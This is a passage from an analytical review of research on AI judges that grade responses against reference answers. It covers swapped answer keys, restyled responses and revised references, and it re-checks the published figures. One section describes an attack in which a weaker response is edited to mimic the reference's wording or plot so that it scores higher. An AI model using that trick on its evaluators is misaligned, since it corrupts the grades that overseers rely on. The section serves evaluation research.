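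References also appear to help when the judge scores one response at a time. Shi and colleagues had judges score each response from 1 to 5 and then compared the scores within each pair. The eleven open judges improved from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. However, the baseline used the old LLMBar rules, so these gains reflect both the reference and the new wording.

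### Weaker models as reference writers

A reference can be useful even if it comes from a model weaker than GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues gave two judges references from much smaller models, Mistral Nemo 12B and Tulu 2 7B. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets other than HREF. The judges used RefEval when given a reference and its reference-free counterpart otherwise.

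| Reference writer | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 73.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 85.0 | 72.6 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 83.4 | 73.1 |
| None | 83.2 | 71.0 |

Nemo's references gave Llama most of the benefit that GPT-4o's did, although Nemo is a much weaker judge than Llama. Tulu's references helped Qwen, even though Tulu had scored only 51.4% as a judge in the study by Liu and colleagues, barely better than guessing. A model can evidently write a useful answer to an instruction even if it can't reliably choose between two other answers.

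The quality of the model writing the references mattered more for Llama, which gained almost nothing from Tulu's references. For Qwen, GPT-4o's references were only 0.4 points better than Tulu's, so some of its improvement may come from RefEval's extra directions rather than the references. Running RefEval with references taken from other instructions would help separate the two effects.

The paper's text overstates how much Tulu's references helped Llama. It compares Llama's 83.4% with those references to a reference-free baseline of 80.3%, but the table gives that baseline as 83.2%. The 80.3% is Llama's score on the Adversarial set alone, so it was probably copied by mistake. With the table's baseline, the gain is 0.2 points instead of 3.1.

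Even Llama's 2.4-point gain from GPT-4o's references is uncertain, because its gain over all five datasets was only 0.3 points. Both figures can be correct only if Llama's accuracy on HREF fell by about eight points with a reference. But the average for Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B on HREF rose slightly, and the average for all eleven judges rose by 7.3 points. So at least one of Llama's published scores is probably wrong.

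### Several references and agreement between judges

Shi and colleagues also collected references from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. RefEval and RefMatch beat the reference-free baselines with references from each of these models, so their advantage doesn't depend on anything peculiar to GPT-4o's answers.

With several references, the judge can compare the same two responses once per reference and take a majority vote. This increased RefEval's average from 78.2% to 78.9% on the four datasets other than HREF, and RefMatch's from 77.0% to 77.9%. RefEval didn't improve on the Adversarial set. A vote can correct a mistake from one unusual reference, but it can't help much when the judge misunderstands the responses in the same way each time.

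A separate table gives 81.4% for a single reference, 82.2% for a vote over three and 82.3% for a vote over five. The single-reference figure doesn't match RefEval's usual 79.1%, though the small gains are consistent with the other results. Counting both orders, five references take ten judging calls per pair instead of two, and a gain of less than one percentage point rarely justifies the extra calls.

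Putting three references into one prompt took less compute but worked less well. In one version, the judge chose the response more similar to the references overall and scored 76.2% on the four datasets. In another, it chose the response with the closest match to any one reference and scored 74.8%. Both did worse than RefEval with one reference, but their prompts also gave the judge much less guidance, so the extra references may not be the cause.

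References also made judges agree with each other more often. On average, two of the eleven judges chose the same response 76.6% of the time with the reference-free counterpart and 81.4% with RefEval. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the common standard a reference provides, but greater accuracy alone would have a similar effect. If two judges each have accuracy p and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Raising p from 73.7% to 79.1% increases this from 61.2% to 66.9%, a slightly larger rise than the actual one. The calculation is only a rough guide because real judges share many mistakes.

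On the Adversarial set, agreement rose by 2.0 points while accuracy rose by 7.1. Without a reference, many judges probably preferred the same polished but wrong response. When the reference corrects some of these judges but not others, accuracy improves but agreement can fall. Agreement rose more on MTBench, by 7.1 points, but that rise is harder to interpret because every judge received the same GPT-4o reference, and a mistake in it could lead them all to the same wrong verdict.

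## What judges do with a reference that is wrong

A mistake in a shared reference does harm only if the judges follow it. Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether judges do, because nobody knows which references are wrong. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers to factual questions with false ones and recorded how thirteen judges graded responses against them.

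### Swapping the answer key

The team took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), plus 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Each question had two references, the original and a swapped one, and two responses, one written to agree with each reference.

In a random swap, the false answer comes from another question in the same dataset and is of the same type as the right answer, such as a person or a date. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes an answer someone might give by mistake. One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The right answer is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap was Joyce John II, and the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The team kept only plausible swaps that none of the thirteen judges took to be true.

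Two references and two responses make four pairings, and the study defines the right verdict for each by the reference alone:

| | Response agrees with the original | Response agrees with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Original reference** | Correct | Incorrect |
| **Swapped reference** | Incorrect | Correct |

The judge marks one response at a time. Its accuracy with each reference is the average over the two pairings in that row. The study's main measure is the gap in accuracy between the rows, and a gap of zero means the judge follows a false reference as closely as a true one. The main prompt comes from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. This prompt calls the reference the "gold target", and its examples count a response as correct if it contains the important information in the target and doesn't contradict the target.

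The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the original reference and then with the swapped one.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 98.0 → 70.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 → 56.7 | 98.7 → 82.3 | 99.2 → 86.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 99.7 → 99.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 99.2 → 85.7 |
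| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 99.5 → 86.5 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 99.7 → 97.8 |

Most judges did far worse with a swapped reference, even though they still only had to notice whether two short texts named the same thing. Larger models were not more resistant to this, and on SciQ with random swaps, Qwen 2.5 32B lost 49.3 points while the 7B version lost 42.3. Training a model to reason at length helped much more than making it larger, at least for the larger Qwen 3. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the judges suffer substantial drops.

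Random swaps did more damage than plausible ones, and the damage was greatest on SciQ. Lee and colleagues suggest that models' knowledge of basic science is very firm, whereas the answer to a "who" question still makes sense with another name in it. The swapping procedure may also have contributed. It sorts answers into types meant for names, dates and quantities, and many science answers, such as "volcanoes", fit none of them. A random swap among these unsorted answers could presumably turn a sentence about Iceland's geology into nonsense, which a judge might be reluctant to accept regardless of the reference.

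### Rejecting both answers

GPT-4o wasn't guessing, even though its accuracy was about 50%. The next table shows the percentage of the time judges accepted each response on SciQ when the reference was a random swap. The middle column is 100 minus the published rate at which the judge correctly rejected the response.

| Judge | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference |
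|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 76.9 | 47.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 76.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 25.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 8.2 | 98.8 |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every response, as if a response had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge, which is impossible when the two conflict. The small reasoning version of Qwen 3 usually accepted a response that agreed with either. Its accuracy of 58.3% is not far from GPT-4o's, but the two judges would give very different grades.

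The paper describes the judges as disregarding the reference. That fits Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which accepted the true answer more often than the matching false one. It doesn't fit GPT-4o, because a judge that ignored the reference would have accepted the true answer.

This also reconciles the study with the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, where references edited to be wrong led judges to reject correct responses. GPT-4o did the same here, rejecting the true answer on 85.5% of SciQ questions after a random swap and on 93.7% after a plausible one. The new result is about responses that repeat the reference's error, which Krumdick and colleagues hardly tested.

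The published breakdown is unreliable for original references, where the average of the figures for the two pairings differs from the main results by up to seven points. For swapped references, which matter more here, the average is within a point of the main results.

### What the judge already knows

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to parametric knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training rather than from its prompt. To test this, they took the questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost vanished. The judges could evidently carry out the grading procedure, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain the earlier drops.

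On these questions, however, the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge's answer, and the judges were about as accurate with it as with their own. So disagreement between judge and reference isn't enough to cause the failure. The judges probably had low confidence in these answers, since the dataset counts them as mistakes. Some of the answers hardly conflicted with the reference. For the word that means separation of church and state, the dataset has "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

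The strength of the knowledge seems to matter more, and two other results support this. For questions whose answer is a person, the team replaced the correct name with that of one of the 50 most viewed or 50 least viewed people in PopQA, by Wikipedia page views. For example, they replaced Buffon with Elizabeth II or Izumi Iimura. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A model has enough information about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a World Cup goalkeeper, but it may have none that rules out Izumi Iimura.

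The other result uses FreshQA's labels for how quickly a fact changes. Gaps were small for fast-changing facts and tended to be larger for facts that change slowly or never. Deferring to the reference makes sense when a fact may have changed since the model's training, although the prompt didn't mention this possibility.

None of these comparisons measures a judge's confidence directly. Famous names also make the false answer more absurd, so the results can't fully separate knowing the right answer from noticing an absurd one. A more direct test would be to ask each judge each question several times beforehand and sort the items by how consistently it answered.

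### Telling the judge to obey

The team tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table gives the gap in percentage points, where a smaller gap means closer adherence to the reference. The first two columns are averages over the four datasets.

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps | SciQ, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 | 48.7 |
| Order to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 | 34.1 |
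| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 | 49.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 41.1 | 5.7 | 65.4 |

The judge was explicitly told that the target might differ from its own knowledge and ordered not to override the target. This removed about a third of the gap for random swaps and very little for plausible ones. Worked examples, including one with Joyce John II as the target, made almost no difference.

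Step-by-step reasoning nearly halved the gap for plausible swaps. According to the paper, it widened the gap for random swaps, but that increase came mostly from SciQ. On PopQA, reasoning cut the random-swap gap from 27.1 to 15.7 points, and on the other two datasets the gap rose by only two or three points.

The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The reference and the response both gave Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan and marked the response wrong. A human grader might well have done the same, or at least questioned the answer key.

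The wording of the grading prompt can also make judges follow the reference much less. With one older prompt, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ rose to 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones. Accuracy with the original reference can't exceed 100%, so GPT-4o's accuracy with a random swap was at most 25.7%. Under that prompt, it must have been grading mainly from its own knowledge.

### The same numbers scored against the truth

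The study counts a judgment as correct when it follows the reference. This makes sense when the reference is more recent than the judge's training, for example when someone new has since taken office. But if the reference is wrong, every label in the bottom row of the pairing table reverses, and a judge's accuracy against the truth is 100% minus its accuracy in the study.

By this measure, GPT-5's 95.3% on SciQ becomes 4.7%. GPT-4o scores 50.2%, because it rejects most of the false answers, and Llama 3.3 70B scores 63.8%. A mistaken answer key would therefore mislead GPT-5 most, even though it looks like the most robust judge in the study. This is an inference from the published figures, and Lee and colleagues did not test it directly. It also applies only to prompts that tell the judge to grade against the reference. GPT-5 followed its instructions, and it might catch many of the same errors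 if the prompt encouraged it to question the reference.

The RefEval prompt falls in between, because it leaves the verdict to the judge but states that the reference is accurate. Whether a strong reasoning model would defer to a mistaken reference under that wording is an open question, but I expect it would fairly often.

Real errors by people or models are also more like plausible swaps than random ones, and judges resisted plausible swaps less. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy against the true answers fell from 50.2% with random swaps to 22.9% with plausible ones, so its own knowledge helped it much less against the plausible swaps.

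Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples in which the reference must override the model's own knowledge. That would help with outdated knowledge, but it would presumably also make judges more likely to follow incorrect references. A judge given only an answer that contradicts its training can't distinguish an updated fact from an error. Including the reference's source and date might help, and the same experiment could test this by adding a line to the prompt.

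### Ignoring a sound reference

Judges also make the opposite error of accepting a wrong response when the reference is right. The swapped-reference data includes cases that pair the original reference with a false response, and weaker judges did badly on these. When the false answers on SciQ were plausible, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 53.5% of them even though the correct answer was in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 30.6% and Qwen 3 30B 16.5%, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 accepted about 1%.

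Pairing a correct reference with a plausible wrong response is closer to everyday use than a random swap, since most references are sound and most wrong responses are plausible. Conflicting knowledge probably didn't cause the judges' errors, because the researchers had excluded any false answer that a judge believed. The weaker judges may have accepted "glaciers" in place of "volcanoes" because both were on the same subject. A better reference can't fix this, because the judges already had a perfect one.

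Ignoring a reference is sometimes reasonable. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a hand check of 30 verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found only one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the annotators had taken it to ask who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The response said that the boy and girl have no names, which answers a more obvious reading of the question, and Gemini accepted it despite the reference. The paper acknowledges that the response is hard to fault.

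That example is the closest in these studies to an adherence problem. The reference contained no false fact, but it was based on one reading of an unclear request, and the judge used another. An ambiguous instruction can therefore make a judge look disobedient when the fault is in the reference.

### Other tasks

There is little evidence from tasks other than short factual questions. For translation, *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) selected Chinese-to-English examples whose human reference translation had itself scored poorly for errors. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B then judged 5,488 translations of the 343 selected source texts. Having a reference helped the judges much less than usual, and sometimes a judge with only the source text did better than one with only the reference. However, the test doesn't control for difficulty, and a passage that a professional translated badly may also be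 hard to judge.

Incomplete references cause similar errors in longer question answering. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines 26 answers that human annotators found factually correct but that an existing dataset marks as wrong based on its references. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.645 and 0.780.

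In the same paper, judges marked 624 answers right or wrong against references. They wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. A developer could accept matches and send mismatches to a judge that has other sources of information.

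*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) contains the closest test for summaries, but its references are sound, so it can't measure the effect of errors. In mathematics, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates wrong answer keys from faulty checking, but it studies their effect on a model in training, not on an AI judge's verdicts. The finance study remains the best direct test of wrong references for worked calculations.

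None of these experiments uses off-instruction pairs. In instruction following, Shi and colleagues came closest by taking references from weaker models, but a weaker model's answer may be right, wrong or just dull, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an error.

The gap matters because an off-instruction reference can be factually correct. In the cube example, a reference that recites the formula conflicts with the instruction but not with the judge's parametric knowledge. To catch the error, the judge would have to check the reference against the request. GPT-4o's resistance to false names may not help here.

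Researchers could easily test this with LLMBar. They could have a second model answer the altered instruction behind each GPTInst pair, then give that answer to the judge as the reference. Comparing the judge's accuracy with this reference, with a sound one and with none would show how much a misread instruction in the reference affects the verdict. Using a different model from the one that wrote the wrong response would keep the two texts from matching merely in style.

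### How many references must be sound

References can be worth using even if some are wrong, provided that the sound ones gain more than the wrong ones lose. Let a₀ be the judge's accuracy without a reference, a_g its accuracy with a sound reference and a_w its accuracy with a wrong one. If a share s of the references is sound, average accuracy with references is

s × a_g + (1 − s) × a_w

This exceeds a₀ only if

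s > (a₀ − a_w) / (a_g − a_w)

as long as a sound reference leaves the judge more accurate than a wrong one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the judge is right 80% of the time without a reference, 90% with a sound one and 40% with a wrong one. The break-even share is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 80%. Each wrong reference costs 40 points of accuracy and each sound one gains 10, so it takes four sound references to make up for one mistake.

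A strong judge usually needs a higher share of sound references than a weak one to break even, because it has less to gain from them. To use made-up figures again, a judge that scores 88% without references, 90% with sound ones and 70% with wrong ones breaks even when 90% of the references are sound. A weaker judge that scores 60% without references, 75% with sound ones and 45% with wrong ones breaks even when half of them are sound.

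The finance study's κ values can replace accuracies in a rough estimate of the break-even share from real data. κ was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human-written one and 0.21 with one edited to be wrong, which puts the break-even share at about 52%. Using GPT-4o's confirmed answers instead of the human-written references, with a κ of 0.61, raises it to about 63%. About the same share of GPT-4's MT-Bench references proved sound, so a set of model-written references with that many errors might have brought no benefit, though the margins of error are wide and the questions weren't the same.

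The more often a judge follows wrong references, the larger the share of references that must be correct for them to improve its accuracy. Lee and colleagues didn't measure accuracy without a reference, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 each gave a different answer from the dataset's on only about a tenth of the SciQ questions. Assuming both would judge 90% of responses correctly without a reference, GPT-4o breaks even when 82% of references are correct and GPT-5 when 92% are, if the errors are random swaps. With plausible swaps, the figures are 88% and 90%, so GPT-4o's lower tendency to follow wrong references hardly helps there.

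Experiments that corrupt references at random may overstate the share of references that must be correct. Real mistakes cluster on hard instructions, where an unaided judge often fails anyway, so a wrong reference reduces accuracy less. The correct references are then concentrated on easier instructions, where accuracy with a reference should be higher than the experiments suggest. To apply the condition properly, a developer would have to check a sample of the actual references and measure the judge's accuracy separately with the correct and the wrong ones.

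A reference changes accuracy only where it changes a verdict, so a developer can look for harm with less work by running the judge with and without references and having a person check only the cases where the two verdicts differ. This misses wrong references that confirm a mistake the judge was already making, but those don't lower accuracy.

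## Tasks with many good answers

Correct references can lower a judge's accuracy too, if the judge treats one good answer as the standard. It may then mark a story down for differing from the reference in plot, length, layout or tone, even though the instruction didn't specify any of these.

Even short answers can have this problem. The judges in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) compare each answer with a list of accepted ones and must reject any synonym not on the list. During development, the team noticed that some lists lacked valid synonyms that many models kept giving. The listed answers were correct, and the team found the gaps only because so many models gave the same missing word. Gaps don't show up this way with stories and poems, because good ones differ from each other as well as from the reference.

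Giving AI judges a correct solution when they marked physics answers made them less lenient with wrong answers but no better at recognising unexpected right ones. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on marking 1,151 answers to school and university questions. When the models had the official solution, the error in their average mark fell from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. The number of answers that people marked zero but all five models gave full marks fell from 13 to two, while the number of fully correct answers that all five marked zero rose from nine to 12.

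Three extra rejections are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the rejected answers show where judges can go wrong. Some questions asked for a rough estimate, such as how many books a library could hold, and any figure of about the right size should have counted. Another rejected answer gave a length as 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. A solution contains the right number but may not specify how much another right answer can differ from it.

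### A sound summary that leads to false accusations

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured the same problem in 310 news summaries from FRANK, a collection in which people have labelled each sentence as factually correct or not. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones for errors. It received the summary alone, with the original article, with a human-written reference summary of the same article, or with both.

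Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The 95% in the table follows from the paper's other figures.

| Shown beside the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
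| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference alone did not help the judge. It may have led the judge to flag more correct sentences as wrong, but that depends on how the researchers matched the judge's criticisms to the labelled sentences. When a small language model did the matching, the rise from 80% to 85% was not statistically significant (p = 0.133). When they matched by overlap with the text the judge had quoted, the rise was just significant (p = 0.047).

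The harm from the reference was much clearer when the judge also had the article. Adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. Two further runs gave nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.619 and 0.627, but all three runs used the same judge and summaries. The judge checked each summary three times and the researchers counted a flag from any check, so the false positive rates are probably higher than a single check would give.

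The likely reason is that a summary includes only part of the article, so a sentence can be faithful to the article and still report something the reference leaves out. The judge finds no support for that sentence in the reference and marks it as an error. The article supports it, but finding the right passage takes more work than comparing two short texts. The paper suggests that the judge makes the easier comparison, though it presents this as an interpretation and didn't measure it.

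The result reversed for questions with a single correct answer. On 500 pairs from HaluEval, a set of questions with one right and one made-up answer each, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with the source knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. According to the paper, part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept.

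In the published results, the judge flagged 88.2% of the made-up answers with the reference and 85.0% with the source knowledge. This difference accounts for about a quarter of the gain in balanced accuracy. The rest came from accepting more correct answers, where the match is easy to see. The reference helped the judge catch made-up answers, but much less than the overall gain suggests.

The paper concludes from these results that a judge shouldn't receive a reference as evidence on open-ended tasks. That is good advice for checking facts, but probably too broad for choosing the better of two responses. If a judge penalises both responses equally for differing from the reference, the verdict stays the same. The reference does harm when the better response is less similar to it than the worse one. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, references with clear directions helped judges choose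 between two summaries.

### A weaker response in the reference's style

If resemblance to the reference affects verdicts, a poor response should do better when edited to look more like the reference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Curse of Knowledge* with 1,056 pairs of responses from twelve kinds of task. GPT-4o-mini edited the weaker response in each pair to bring its wording and structure closer to the reference. For open questions, for example, it could make at most three changes, such as copying the opening "Three key factors are", and could not change the facts or reasoning.

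The table shows accuracy in percent, first without the reference in the prompt and then with it.

| Judge | Original pairs | Weaker response restyled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67.1 → 69.8 | 60.9 → 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 → 74.0 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 → 70.6 | 56.7 → 56.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 68.6 → 72.6 | 62.1 → 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 → 72.9 | 64.3 → 59.8 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 → 76.3 | 64.9 → 63.9 |

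The reference helped every judge on the original pairs and hurt every judge on the restyled ones. Restyling lowered accuracy by an average of 12.8 points when the judges had the reference and 8.3 points when they didn't, so about 4.5 points of the loss depended on the reference being in the prompt. The rest may have occurred because the edits made the weaker responses more attractive in general, or even improved their quality.

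Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable to this bias. On the restyled pairs alone, the reference hurt the three reasoning models (the bottom half of the table) more than the others, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1. But their extra loss from restyling when the reference was present averaged 4.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the other three. By that measure, the two groups were about equally sensitive to style.

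A second experiment changed the content of stories by having a model add key events from a reference story. An attack counted as successful if the judge's score rose by at least half a point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, scores rose by that much for 53% of the altered stories, against 8% of unaltered stories. The added events could have improved some of the stories, so the rise may not be due entirely to bias. A control that added equally good events from elsewhere would show how much of the rise came from matching the reference.

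### Revising a response into its own reference

RevisEval, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is based on the idea that a reference should differ from a response only where the response is flawed. It picks one of the two responses at random and revises it into the reference, using the other as guidance. If the picked response is already good enough, the reviser returns it unchanged.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to name the word group of "Happy, Joyful". The first response is "Happy -> Emotions" and the second is "Emotions". GPT-4's own answer was that the words are synonyms, which is reasonable but unlike either response. With this answer as the reference, GPT-4 faulted both responses for not mentioning synonyms and chose the first, which classifies only one of the words. With RevisEval, the reference was "Emotions", and GPT-4 chose the second response.

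The example also shows a weakness. That reference was identical to the second response, so the reviser had in effect already decided the comparison. This leaves the judge little reason to disagree, even if the reviser is wrong.

The next table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent on three sets of response pairs. AlpacaFarm has 501 pairs of responses to varied instructions, and the MT-Bench set has 1,284 pairs from the first round of its conversations.

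| Test set | No reference | GPT-4's direct answer | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.6 | 79.9 | 79.0 |
| MT-Bench | 81.2 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9 | 67.7 | 72.9 |

On LLMBar, where one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't, an ordinary answer worked about as well as a revision, with a difference of 0.9 points, or about four of the 419 pairs. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4's direct answer lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while the revision raised it by 2.0. Adapting the reference therefore seems worthwhile mainly when responses can be good in different ways.

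This is even clearer with story endings. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.24 without a reference, 0.18 with a human-written one and 0.25 with a revised one. For a Llama 3.1 8B model trained as a judge, the figures were 0.26, 0.09 and 0.26. The human-written endings lowered the correlation, especially for the small judge, and revising them brought it back to about the same level as with no reference.

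### How similar a reference needs to be

Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the similarity between reference and response. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare texts by meaning. They also divided the judge's performance with a reference by its performance without one, so a ratio above 1 means the reference helped. The fixed reference below is GPT-4's direct answer for MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm and a human-written text for the other tasks.

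| Task | Similarity, fixed | Ratio, fixed | Similarity, revised | Ratio, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65.1 | 1.20 | 63.0 | 1.18 |
| Describing data | 59.1 | 0.98 | 76.4 | 1.00 |
| MT-Bench | 25.0 | 1.00 | 30.3 | 1.02 |
| Summaries | 23.5 | 1.02 | 35.6 | 1.06 |
| AlpacaFarm | 13.0 | 0.95 | 35.7 | 1.03 |
| Story endings | 12.9 | 0.74 | 27.6 | 1.05 |

Fixed references did the most harm on the two tasks where they were least similar to the responses. Revising the references made them more similar to the responses on both tasks and turned the loss into a small gain. In translation, the human references were already close to the responses, so revising them did not help.

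However, the table doesn't show a similarity level above which references become useful. A fixed reference with a similarity of 59 made the judging of data descriptions slightly worse, while revised references with a similarity of 28 improved the judging of story endings. The tasks also differ in many other ways, such as how much the judge needs to know. A better test would compare references of varying similarity for the same responses, if the references were all equally good answers.

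### Verbosity, position and weak judges

Zhang and colleagues say their LLMBar result shows that RevisEval reduces the bias toward long or polished responses. The gain of 6.4 points over judging without a reference supports this, since LLMBar's wrong responses often look better than the correct ones. But using GPT-4's direct answers as references produced a slightly larger gain, so any reduction in this bias comes from having a reference rather than from adapting it. A test of verbosity bias would also need to separate length from the other features that make a wrong response appealing.

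The evidence on position is better. The table shows how often, in percent, the verdict changed when the two responses swapped places.

| Judge and test set | No reference | Ordinary reference | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, LLMBar | 17.9 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench | 10.3 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm | 20.0 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LLMBar | 44.6 | 32.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 49.1 | 22.8 | 20.5 |
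| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaFarm | 61.1 | 34.1 | 30.1 |

Revised references gave the most consistent verdicts in every row, but an ordinary reference provided most of the improvement in all of them except GPT-4 on AlpacaFarm. There, an ordinary reference made the verdicts less consistent, and a revised one left them about as consistent as with no reference.

The LLMBar figures show the opposite effect from the original LLMBar experiments, in which a self-generated reference made GPT-4 slightly less consistent on the Adversarial set. However, the two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different baselines. The RevisEval paper's prompt without a reference calls for a general assessment of qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, while the earlier baseline already had rules about following the instruction.

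Swapping the responses also misses a source of inconsistency in RevisEval. RevisEval chooses at random which response to revise, so a second run could produce a different reference and perhaps a different verdict. Revising each response in turn and counting how often the verdict changes would measure this.

For weak models, the paper reports an average gain of over 1.5%, but it came from comparing responses to a reference with automatic similarity measures, not from giving the reference to a weak judge. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to revise responses, then took a vote among several measures, including BLEU and ROUGE, on which response was closer to the revision. The vote averaged 61.4% accuracy across the three test sets, compared with 59.9% for a Llama model trained to judge without a reference.

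The gain came almost entirely from AlpacaFarm, where accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.5%. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.4% on MT-Bench, and both methods were barely better than guessing on LLMBar. Having the Llama judge read the Llama revisions worked better than the vote, averaging 65.9% in the paper's main results and about 63.6% in a later table. The similarity measures are useful mostly when a second judging call costs too much. With revisions by GPT-4, they came close to GPT-4 judging without a reference.

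### Does the revision keep the misreading?

Revision seems risky when the chosen response answers the wrong question. In the cube example, the reviser could tidy the explanation of the formula and correct its muddled sentence without calculating anything. The reference would then resemble the off-instruction response even more closely than an ordinary wrong reference would.

Two of the paper's examples show that revision can repair mistakes of this kind. One instruction was to convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit, and the revision corrected the response from 77 °F to 59 °F. Another was to put a list of fruit in alphabetical order, and the revision restored two repeated items that the response had dropped. Both responses attempted the right task, though, so they were easier to repair than an answer to a different question would be.

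The average ratings are stronger evidence. GPT-4o rated correctness from 1 to 5, giving LLMBar's responses an average of about 3.2 and the revised references 4.75. In Neighbor and GPTInst, whose wrong responses usually answer a different instruction, the references averaged 4.72 and 4.73. The reviser starts from the wrong response about half the time, so these averages would be much lower if it usually kept the misreading and GPT-4o noticed.

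But GPT-4o might not notice these departures, since LLMBar was created because judges overlook them. Accuracy is a second check. Revised references raised GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar from 72.6% to 79.0%, only 0.9 points below direct answers, which contain nothing from the wrong response. If the revisions had frequently contained misreadings, the gap would probably have been larger.

Much of this safety may come from the second response. When the reviser starts from an LLMBar response that doesn't follow the instruction, it also sees one that does. Zhang and colleagues found that when the reviser didn't see the other response, the reference was unlike that response and favoured the one it was revised from. There is no second response to guide the reviser when a judge scores responses one at a time, and a second response gives no such guidance if it misreads the instruction in the same way as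 the first.

In one of the paper's examples, a story began with a two-year-old cousin eating an apple. The response continued with a boy who brought apples from his class and dropped them, and the revision kept this odd plot and improved only the sentences. With the revision as the reference, GPT-4 scored the response 3 out of 5, much closer to the human score of 3.8 than the 1 it gave with a human-written ending as the reference. Keeping the plot did no harm because the judge was assessing fluency, but in judging instruction adherence, a reference that keeps the plot could hide the response's main fault.

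An experiment on LLMBar could settle the question directly. Researchers would revise both the right and the wrong response in every pair, once with the other response visible and once without, and have people check whether each revision follows the instruction. They could then compare how accurate the judge is when given each kind of reference.

### References and model families

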